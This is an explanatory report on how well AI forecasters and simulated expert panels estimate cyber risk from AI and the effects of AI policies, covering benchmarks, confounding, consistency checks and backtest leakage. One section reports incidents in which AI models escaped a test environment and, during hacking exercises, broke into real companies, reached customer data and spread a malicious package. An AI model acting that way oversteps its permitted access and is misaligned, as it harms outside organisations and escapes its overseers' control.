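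Nobody knows the true probability that a given cyberattack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their simulated panels on questions with known answers. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym. In CyberGym, for example, AI agents write code to trigger 1,507 known software flaws. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98 (0.87 to 0.95 in the paper's first version, from February 2026). The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. Two of the three open-weight models did about as well, but the third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

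These are good results, but estimating a benchmark score is different from estimating the risk of an attack. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation was 0.30 on BountyBench and negative on the other two benchmarks. Naming the agents helped much more than describing the benchmark, which made little difference. The panels were therefore relying mainly on knowing which AI models are good, and that knowledge doesn't extend to criminals, victims or money. The panel members also answered in a single round, so the test doesn't show whether discussion improves their estimates.

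On CyberGym, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than every agent they could see. A company assessing a new leading model is in the same position. The panel members' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so a safety team shouldn't treat the top of such a range as a worst case.

Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts had estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed in developing malware with the help of AI systems of increasing ability, given a 25% chance without AI. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8 points, so both were closer to it than the second human panel was.

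This shows that a simulated panel can produce estimates similar to a human panel's, but the similarity is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so if GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from the first, it must have been at least 11.6 points from the second. Nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

The researchers also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study and again found that the simulated panel agreed closely with human experts on probabilities but less closely on counts. The Claude Opus 4.1 panel expected more capable AI to increase the number of gangs and attempts by more than the human experts did, whereas SaferAI's simulated panel had given lower quantities than human experts. A regulator therefore can't correct simulated panels by multiplying all their quantities by the same number.

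One disagreement between the simulated panels and the human experts came from a misread question. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those victims pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by this 30%, but four of the five members of each panel started from the average over all victims, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Because $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000, and the largest gaps SaferAI had found were also 70%, the same misreading may explain some of those gaps too.

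The written reasons made this mistake easy to trace, and the question was easy to rerun, both of which are advantages over a human panel. But the mistake stood out because the estimates were below both the human experts' answers and the baseline. SaferAI had no human answers for eight of its nine scenarios, and its panel sometimes went below the baseline for other reasons, so a reviewer could easily have missed a similar mistake in those eight.

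A simulated panel has fewer independent opinions than it appears to. Before the discussion, estimates from different roles on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, and estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models was still 4.4. Five simulated experts who agree to within half a point are therefore closer to one expert answering five times, but an official might mistake their agreement for certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round estimates and by the differences between language models. A company could do this by running every question on three or four models from different developers.

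### What the comparisons leave untested

Lorenz and Fritz say a reliable panel must answer questions with known answers accurately and adjust its estimates in response to evidence. They count agreement with human experts as further support. A panel can pass all these tests and still be inaccurate about real incidents, because matching benchmark scores shows only that it can estimate AI models' capabilities, and matching experts shows only that its reasoning is roughly similar to theirs.

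The panels' estimates are hard to check against real incidents because criminals don't publish their failed attacks and many victims don't report successful ones. The panels also estimate rates under stated assumptions, and a single attack is compatible with many different rates. If a panel estimates that 3% of attempts succeed and one attempt does, the true rate could still be 1% or 10%.

Yearly damage figures can still provide a rough test of a risk model. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the figures show no change, its builders have good reason to review it. The builders would need to check whether companies had improved their security, since that could keep damage down. The prediction that late-2025 AI would increase phishing damage is already old enough to start testing this way.

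### A human estimate of the risk from computer worms

Human panels on AI-enabled attacks also have problems, as a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) shows. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked how much AI could increase the damage from worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. They estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms destroyed or locked up data in 2017, and both relied on attack code that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call such code an elite exploit, meaning that it takes control of widely used software over the internet without the victim clicking on anything, and that very few hackers can write it.

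The survey asked respondents to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit within three months, and that anyone could download the AI without safeguards. In summer 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version.

| Median answers for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
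|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance if AI can help write elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage if AI can help write elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

(The first row is a calculation from the increases of 3.5 and 3 times that Halstead and Righetti report.)

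The respondents' two sets of baseline answers are not very consistent. Halstead and Righetti calculate that the probabilities in the first row imply expected damage of about $2.4 billion for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters, if such a worm does between $10 billion and $100 billion of damage. The same people gave figures six to ten times higher when asked about the damage from all worms. Smaller worms could account for some of the difference, but the largest worms probably do most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti find the higher figures implausible because damage between 2009 and 2025 averaged roughly $1 billion a year.

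If human forecasters overestimate expected damage, very unlikely outcomes are one likely cause. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, and few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% one. SaferAI's simulated panel tended to leave out extreme cases, so a simulated panel could easily underestimate expected damage.

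The respondents were more consistent about the effect of AI than about dollar amounts. Every comparison in the table gives an increase of three to five times. Halstead and Righetti also built a risk model from each type of attacker's ability and willingness to release a worm. They used it to estimate the extra damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Even a range that wide can be enough for some decisions. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year and prevented half of the extra damage would be worth the money at either end of the range. Most respondents thought that safeguards, or giving defenders the model four months early, would reduce the risk compared with an unrestricted release, but they disagreed widely about how much of the damage safeguards would prevent.

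The survey's forecasts of when AI would reach this ability appear too late. The report's summary gives median dates of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, while a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier Claude model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos had not demonstrated an exploit that met every part of the definition, and Anthropic limited access to it. But Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an unrestricted model of its ability would qualify, and they think the survey's dates are too late. A company that had planned around those dates would have been several years late, but the survey's estimates of what would happen if AI had the ability are still usable.

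### Break-ins that no attacker planned

All of these risk models start with a person or state that intends an attack. Between July and September 2026, however, AI companies disclosed break-ins that nobody had intended. On July 21, OpenAI announced that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during hacking exercises.

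Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company, got in through weak passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

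SaferAI's nine models and GovAI's worm model include no scenario in which an AI model attacks a real company by mistake, so they could not have given these events a probability, however good their experts were. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely new kinds of threat would need a different approach.

It is unclear whether any AI forecaster had estimated the probability of such a break-in beforehand. A forecast of all three Anthropic incidents would have to predate April 2026, when the first occurred, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed people, not AI forecasters, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, after the first incident but before the disclosures. Respondents thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050, but the questions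 concerned events that kill many people, so their answers are of little use for estimating the chance of a break-in during testing.

Anthropic's review counted both incidents and the occasions on which one could have happened, data that the risk models lacked. It covered 141,006 test runs, and SC Media reports that models gained unauthorized access in six of them, or about one in 23,500. A forecaster should have considered a break-in extremely unlikely in any single run but, if it had known the rate, should have expected several across all the runs.

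The runs were not independent. Four of the six hit the same company, and all six depended on the test machines being online. A more useful forecast would therefore separate the chance that a test environment is connected to the internet by mistake from the chance that a model then attacks a real target. A company could have a simulated panel estimate both before each series of tests, then check the connections and logs and score the panel against what the company's models did.

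## Forecasting what an AI policy would do

To choose between policies, a regulator needs to know how much each one would change the risk. A regulator can get an estimate from an AI forecaster within minutes, but it is very hard to check, because no one can observe what would have happened if the country had chosen differently. The estimate may also answer a different question from the one the regulator had in mind.

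FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a case like this. Its author asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if Congress paused the training of leading AI models before the end of 2026, and how likely if Congress did not. Claude answered 62% and 8%. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would act so quickly only after an enormous shock, and that damage on this scale is much more likely in a world with such a shock. Both forecasts could therefore be accurate even if a pause would make AI much safer, but a senator could easily conclude from them that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

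This problem is called confounding. Another factor, here the shock, makes both the policy and the harm more likely, so the two tend to occur together regardless of how the policy affects the harm.

### How a useful law can look harmful

Suppose 1,000 countries are deciding whether to require licenses for advanced AI systems. Requiring licenses halves a country's chance of a serious incident in the following year. But countries mostly pass licensing laws after a serious incident, and countries that have had one incident are more likely to have another.

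| Countries with an incident in the following year | Licensing law | No licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in the past | 30 of 150 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| No serious incident in the past | 2 of 50 (4%) | 60 of 750 (8%) |
| All countries | 32 of 200 (16%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

In each of the first two rows, licensing halves the risk. In the last row, countries with licensing have 60% more incidents than countries without it. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if they give a 16% chance of an incident to a country with licensing and 10% to a country without it. But a minister who repeals the licensing law because of those forecasts will double the country's risk.

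The totals mislead because they compare different mixes of countries. Three quarters of the countries with licensing had a past incident, compared with one in sixteen of those without. To recover the effect, apply both sets of rates to the same mix. A fifth of all the countries had a past incident, so if every country had licensing, the risk would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%. If none did, it would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8% = 14.4%. In the usual notation, where *z* is a country's history,

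P(incident | do(law)) = Σ P(incident | law, *z*) × P(*z*).

The "do" means someone imposes the law regardless of what would normally lead to it. An ordinary conditional forecast uses P(*z* | law) instead of P(*z*), so it gives too much weight to countries that were already in trouble.

This works only if past incidents are the only factor that affects both the law and the risk. Suppose that half of the 200 countries with a past incident are home to a large AI developer, and that without licensing the risk is 60% in those countries and 20% in the others. Licensing still halves the risk in both groups, but 90 of the 100 countries with a developer pass the law, compared with 60 of the 100 without one. An analyst who doesn't know about the developers will find incidents in 22% of the countries with licensing and 28% of those without. Licensing will seem to reduce the risk by about a fifth, when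 it actually halves it. Other omissions would make the law look more effective than it is. If countries with competent governments are more likely to pass licensing laws and also have fewer incidents for other reasons, the analyst will attribute some of the effect of competence to the law.

Splitting the data by every factor one can think of can also mislead. If licensing works by keeping dangerous models off the market, comparing only countries with the same number of dangerous models on the market will hide that benefit.

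### Asking an AI forecaster for the effect

We can't compare a real AI policy's effects across a thousand countries, so a forecaster has to imagine the cases to compare. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster could forecast every combination of the policy, the outcome and whatever else might matter, then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations. No human panel would agree to forecast them all, but an AI could do it for roughly $90 to $200 at FutureSearch's default prices. At least one company already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Adding combinations also can't make up for a cause that nobody thought to include, and most of the 1,024 would be so unlikely to occur that no one will ever be able to check the forecasts for them.

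FutureSearch takes a simpler approach. For decision forecasts, it tells the model to imagine advising the person about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. The model is supposed to account for how other people would react, so a forecast about delaying a release should allow for a rival releasing first. The method uses no causal diagram or list of variables to control for.

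FutureSearch says the method needs four conditions: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. If any condition fails, the forecaster starts reasoning about how the decision came about. A foundation choosing whether to fund a project meets all four. A safety institute deciding whether to ask for a delay might come close. An act of Congress does not meet them, because hundreds of people decide, it may take years, and the next Congress can repeal it. FutureSearch admits it hasn't fixed its own example about the pause.

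FutureSearch thinks decision forecasts work about as well as advice from a great human forecaster, but it bases this on reading the model's reasoning and reports no test of accuracy. The underlying forecaster has a track record on ordinary questions, which may not carry over to decision forecasts. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) tested models that predict numerical series, using data on store prices and sales. When stores set prices in response to demand, more data made the sales forecasts more accurate but did not improve the estimates of what a price change would do. For some models, extra information about what had moved the prices improved the forecasts but made the estimates of the price effect worse. This result shows why someone buying a policy forecaster shouldn't choose it by leaderboard rank alone, although the models tested were not language models reading the news.

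### Testing conditional forecasts, and replaying a game

A tester can at least score an ordinary conditional forecast when its condition comes true. Scoring is slow for the policies that matter most. If each policy has a 1.5% chance of passing, the tester needs about 67 forecasts to expect to score one.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten, which reports the finding from conversations with the institute's staff, gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear. The models did not seem to fully understand what a conditional question was. The staff expect gradual improvement as models get smarter, but in November 2026 they thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess how the systems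 compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better measure within a few months.

For causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on Civilization in which players found cities, develop technology and fight wars. A researcher can save a game, change one thing, and continue both versions to observe both outcomes that a causal forecast compares.

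In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stopped games at turn 60 and gave language models a report of about 300 lines on each civilization's cities, money, technology and history, along with maps. The models then forecast events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether the Komi civilization would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. In two pilot tests, the researchers changed the saved game, either by switching one civilization's government to a republic or by adding 500 gold to its treasury. They asked the models for forecasts with and without telling them about the change, and compared both sets of forecasts with what happened in the changed game.

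All nine models in the comparison forecast better when they were told about the change. The average gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the extra gold. This result is encouraging, but the test is undemanding. A model that has been told about an extra 500 gold can improve its forecast of a treasury's size by adding 500. A causal test would compare a model's predicted difference between the two versions of the game with the actual difference.

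Lee and colleagues also checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was responding to the change itself or just to being given a condition. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic it was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. They conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition. That is probably right, but a model can respond to a change and still be badly wrong about its consequences. The 0.360 score is also hard to reconcile with the gains, unless the changed games turned out so differently that forecasts made without knowing about the change were even worse.

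The models weren't very good at forecasting Freeciv games. On the ordinary yes-or-no questions, their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so the best only slightly beat a constant forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25. They could read the reports, since they almost always answered questions about turn 60 correctly. In a separate small pilot, ten people forecast 24 numerical quantities, such as how many cities a civilization would have. Their combined forecasts were about as accurate as spreading the probability evenly over the possible ranges.

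Lee and colleagues call the tests a demonstration. They have not yet released the part with ordinary conditional questions, so nobody can compare plain, conditional and causal forecasts in the same game. They also score forecasts against a single continuation of each game, in which luck can easily outweigh the effect of 500 gold. As a next step, they suggest running each version many times with different random events, which would fix this. A harder problem is that the computer players follow fixed rules. An AI company facing a licensing law can hire lawyers, move abroad or split a model into two that each fall below the limit, and much of a law's effect depends on such responses.

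### Predicting social-science experiments

There is much better evidence on a narrower causal question, which is how people respond to something they read. Researchers can check these predictions against experiments that randomly assign participants to different groups, so the difference between the groups measures the effect without confounding.

The main study is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, which Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They described imaginary participants to GPT-4, including their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political views, and had it simulate how each would answer after seeing the experiment's material. The predicted effect was the difference between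 the simulated groups' answers.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects, which means the predictions account for about 72% of the variation in the results. The correlation was also high for experiments that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so its accuracy did not come simply from memorized results.

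But GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley. A correlation doesn't show this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. People also overestimate effects, as taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* notes, and combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

An error of this size could change a decision. In the earlier example of a delayed release, halving the share of the loss that the delay prevents would raise the threshold for acting from 2% to 4%, so a 3% risk would no longer justify the delay. Forecasters can correct predicted effects in survey experiments by halving them, because hundreds of real results show that the predictions are about twice as large as the real effects. They can't work out a similar correction for AI laws, because nobody has hundreds of measured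 effects to work from.

The predictions were also less accurate for a second set of 15 megastudies, large projects that each compare many ways of changing people's attitudes or behavior. These covered 606 effects and, according to taz, involved field experiments. Pooled expert forecasts were about as accurate, so such effects seem to be harder for anyone to predict. Other studies have found similar limits. *The AI interviewer* cites one in which a language model was about 78% accurate on 276 field experiments in economics, and another in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, licensing might work only if the regulator has enough staff to carry out inspections. A forecaster that misses this would give the same advice to a country with 200 inspectors and one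 with none.

Newer models may not be better at simulating people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study in which training language models to be assistants made them worse at imitating people, and the effect grew with each generation of models. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) write in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants give valid estimates of causal effects.

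A regulator could reasonably use this method to narrow five wordings of a warning label to two, and then test those two on real people. The method provides much weaker support for forecasting the effects of licensing, which depend mainly on how a few companies and governments behave over several years.

### Simulating AI policies

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) applied language models directly to AI policy in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*. They chose three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm they used three short stories, written by GPT-4 and set in the United States about five years in the future. Members of the public had read the stories and suggested remedies, such as teaching digital literacy in schools or having news publishers disclose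 their use of AI.

There were 31 suggestions for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in about two billion ways. The researchers searched these combinations with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random combinations, keeps and recombines the best, and makes occasional random changes. For each combination, a language model rewrote the stories as if those policies were in force. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated from 1 to 5 how severe the harm was before and after the rewrite, and how many people it affected. The algorithm then weighed the improvement together with the policies' cost, which the researchers had estimated themselves, and how much the public liked them.

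The number of policies the program chose depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights, it usually chose one, and the severity rating fell by 1.28 points. For political manipulation, that policy required technology companies to be open about how they collect and use data. When only the reduction in harm counted, the program chose 11 policies on average and the rating fell by 1.76 points, so about ten extra policies lowered it by less than half a point more. One set of 12 policies for sensationalism included four that the researchers considered legally or technically impossible, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent the facts.

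The researchers checked o3-mini's ratings against those of 109 Americans, who rated 18 stories. The correlation was 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected. This shows that the model can predict how bad a story will seem to the public, but not that a policy would work. Barnett and colleagues say they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction. A model that rewrites a story to include a policy will normally write one in which the policy helps, so the method can't reliably detect that a disclosure rule does nothing or that companies get around it.

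A fall of 1.28 points on a five-point scale also can't be used in a cost-benefit calculation, because it isn't a change in the probability or size of a loss. The researchers suggest using the method to find policies that deserve proper study. It seems suitable for that, especially for noticing when one cheap and popular policy would provide most of the benefit of a long list of policies.

### A treaty with a 1% chance

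Some people in AI safety are working toward a treaty in which the United States and China would slow down AI development and verify it by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters how likely such a treaty was, and FutureSearch's system gave 1% while Preseen's gave 2.2%. Scott Alexander, whose movement has put much of its money and energy into the effort, had an "uh oh" moment but then set the forecasts aside. He argued that the question was probably unlike those the systems are good at, and that AI experts have predicted AI better than superforecasters have. He concedes that it looks bad to reject the forecasters the first time they really challenge one's views.

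These are fair reasons to doubt the forecasts, but they would apply equally to a forecast of 30%, which Alexander might have been happier to accept. The known errors are also mostly about how fast AI improves, and a forecaster who gave AI too low a chance of solving a Millennium problem hasn't necessarily underestimated the chance of a treaty. The wording of the question may matter more, since a treaty that relied on human inspectors might not count.

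Even if the forecasts are accurate, they don't settle whether the effort is worthwhile. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a treaty with the campaign, *p*₀ the chance without it, *V* the value of the treaty and *C* the cost of the campaign. The campaign is worth its cost if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*.

Suppose the campaign costs $100 million and the treaty would avoid $1 trillion in losses. If the campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 0.9% to 1%, it is worth $1 billion, ten times its cost, even though it will almost certainly fail. If it instead raises the chance from 60% to 60.005%, it is worth only $50 million, half its cost, even though there will probably be a treaty.

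A low forecast still limits how much the campaign can achieve. If the 1% already assumes that the campaign goes ahead, the campaign can't have added more than one percentage point. With a treaty worth $1 trillion, it could be worth up to $10 billion. With a treaty worth only $5 billion, it could be worth at most $50 million, less than it costs. Preseen's 2.2% would raise that limit to $110 million, so in this case the choice between the two forecasters could matter. (If the forecasts assume no campaign, there is no such limit.)

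Confounding also affects estimates of *V*. Governments are most likely to sign such a treaty after something frightening has happened, so worlds with a treaty may well have more disasters than worlds without one. Simply comparing the two could give the treaty a negative value even if it would help. The funder needs to know how much a treaty would help in situations where the campaign is likely to determine whether one is signed, for instance if the two governments suddenly want a deal and need verification technology that is ready to use.

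Asking an AI forecaster for *p*₁ and *p*₀ directly would not reliably show how much a grant to the campaign helps, even though the grant meets FutureSearch's four conditions much better than the treaty itself does. The difference between 0.9% and 1% is far too small to trust. FutureSearch's documentation describes a system that never forecasts below 3%, and such a system would give 3% both times and make every campaign look useless.

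The numbers are easier to work with if the question is split into parts. Suppose there is a 5% chance that both governments will want a treaty and, if they do, a 20% chance that the verification technology will be ready in time. The chance of a treaty is then 1%. If the campaign raised the second figure to 40%, the chance of a treaty would double to 2%. A funder can ask engineers whether the money would make that much difference, and can check after a year whether the technology has advanced as promised. The funder should also ask what else $100 million could do, because a campaign for incident reporting might cost the same and prevent more harm.

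## How to judge forecasts of events that have no precedent

Contests can score an AI forecaster on elections and oil prices because they can ask many questions that resolve within months. They can't do the same for its forecast of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe next year, because catastrophes are so rare that outcomes provide very little evidence about whether a small probability was right.

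Suppose one forecaster puts the risk in each of many similar cases at 1%, another puts it at 3%, and one of them is right. Every time disaster strikes, the odds in favor of the 3% forecaster triple. Every time it doesn't, those odds fall by about 2% (a factor of 0.97/0.99). If the true risk is 3%, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

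per case. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes a total rise of ln 20, about 3.0, and therefore about 228 independent cases. If the true risk is 1%, the odds move toward the 1% forecaster instead, by

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.03) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 0.0092

per case, and it takes about 325. These are averages, so a lucky or unlucky run could change them a lot. Telling a 10% risk from a 30% one, also a factor of three, takes only 20 to 26 cases.

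A forecast of the yearly chance of a catastrophe gets only one test case a year. A catastrophe in the first year would favor a forecast of 3% over one of 1% by only 3 to 1, and it would take 147 years without one to favor 1% over 3% by 20 to 1. AI will also change so much over those 147 years that the later years won't be the same kind of case as the early ones.

Counting every company or country as a separate case doesn't help much, because the same new model or software flaw could cause trouble in all of them. Under the formula given earlier for correlated forecasts, even an unlimited number of cases is equivalent to only about 100 independent ones if every pair has a correlation of 0.01. A regulator therefore has to judge these forecasts by something other than their outcomes.

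### Consistency checks

Contradictions between forecasts are visible immediately. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that thieves will steal a leading AI model's weights by 2030. It gives a 30% chance that, if they do, someone will use the weights in an attack that costs more than $1 billion. In answer to a separate question, it gives a 1% chance that both will happen. But the rules of probability require

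P(theft and attack) = P(theft) × P(attack given theft) = 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%.

In the earlier example of a delayed release, acting was justified if the risk was above 2%. With the same threshold here, an official would act after multiplying the probabilities of the two parts, but not after asking directly for the probability that both events happen.

Anyone who could bet at the model's own odds would also make a certain profit:

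| Result in cents of each bet | No theft | Theft, no attack | Theft and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy for 1 cent a contract that pays $1 if both happen | −1 | −1 | +99 |
| Sell for 30 cents a contract that pays $1 if an attack follows a theft (void if there is no theft) | 0 | +30 | −70 |
| Sell for 6 cents a contract that pays 30 cents if there is a theft | +6 | −24 | −24 |
| Total | +5 | +5 | +5 |

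The 5-cent profit is the gap between 6% and 1%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses such guaranteed profits to measure how badly a set of forecasts conflicts. It tests forecasters built on eight language models against ten rules. A set of forecasts failed if the conflict was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the rule in the example above 41% of the time on questions from forecasting sites and 66% of the time on questions from news articles. It failed the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, more than half the time.

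Some of these failures also predicted accuracy. Forecasters that broke the example's rule more severely had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the news questions. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam were less closely correlated with Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38), so the rule measured something more than general ability. Other rules were much less useful for predicting accuracy. The correlation for the rule about opposites was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. These figures come from a small number of forecasters built on 2024 models, so they may not hold for current systems.

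A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule about opposites and gives the same answer however a tester words the question. But it breaks the rule in the example, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be part of the reason that rule is more informative.

Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, less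 accurate.

Yuan and colleagues therefore used the reasons behind the forecasts. For each question they generated related ones, such as its opposite and stricter or looser versions, and GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each one separately. They trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasons and then revise the forecasts. On 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Without the reasons, the score improved by 2.7%. Averaging ten runs on the same question improved it by 6.6%, so much of the benefit might come from making more forecasts.

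They also found that Platt scaling, the standard correction that pushes forecasts away from 50%, made their forecasts slightly less accurate and increased one measure of inconsistency by 28%. With the constant of 1.73 from the earlier section, the correction lowers the probabilities of three equally likely outcomes from 33% to about 23% each, so they add up to only 69%. A company that corrects its forecasts this way should run the consistency checks afterward.

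A perfect score on a consistency test can't establish the size of a small risk, because two forecasters can be perfectly consistent and still disagree about it. If one gives the theft a 20% chance and the attack 5%, the chance of both is 1%. If the other also gives the theft 20% but gives the attack 15%, the chance of both is 3%. A second benchmark by Paleka and colleagues has 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Testers can then check whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, which will provide some evidence on longer forecasts.

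### Backtests and leakage

A tester could ask a model to forecast shocks that have already happened. For example, the model could forecast, as though it were December 2016, whether a computer worm would do $10 billion of damage the next year, as NotPetya did. Such backtests give results in an afternoon, but the results are valid only if the model has no information about the outcome.

When a model is backtested on questions that have already been resolved, the question itself can reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to meeting a time traveler from 2035 who knows whether humanity will find alien life before 2040 and asks you to guess. The answer must be yes, because in 2035 the traveler couldn't yet know that it was no. Similarly, in 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100.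 But a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can infer that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set and at least 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

People write backtests about unprecedented events such as NotPetya because those events happened. A forecaster that expected every disaster would do very well on a list of famous disasters, so the list also has to include disasters that experts feared at the time but that never happened.

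Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The ranking of the pages reflected later events. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked Google's date filter on 393 questions. For 71% of the questions, they found at least one page with major leakage, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. In one case, the filter returned a 2016 article on North Korea whose sidebar mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

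A language model then forecast 93 of the questions. With pages that contained no later information, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as without search (0.244). With pages that leaked a lot of later information, its score was 0.108. A company that saw only the 0.108 might have concluded that it had an excellent forecaster.

Careful builders can keep leakage much lower. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of the search results their system received contained later information. They had a language model flag suspicious results, then checked 502 results by hand, both flagged and unflagged. Even at that rate, if leaks occurred at random and the system read 50 results per question, it would see at least one leak on 56% of questions. But the effect on the system's accuracy seems to have been small. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161,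 and replacing the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50% changed it to 0.1166. The language model missed 9 of the 25 leaks found by hand, so these tests may understate the effect somewhat.

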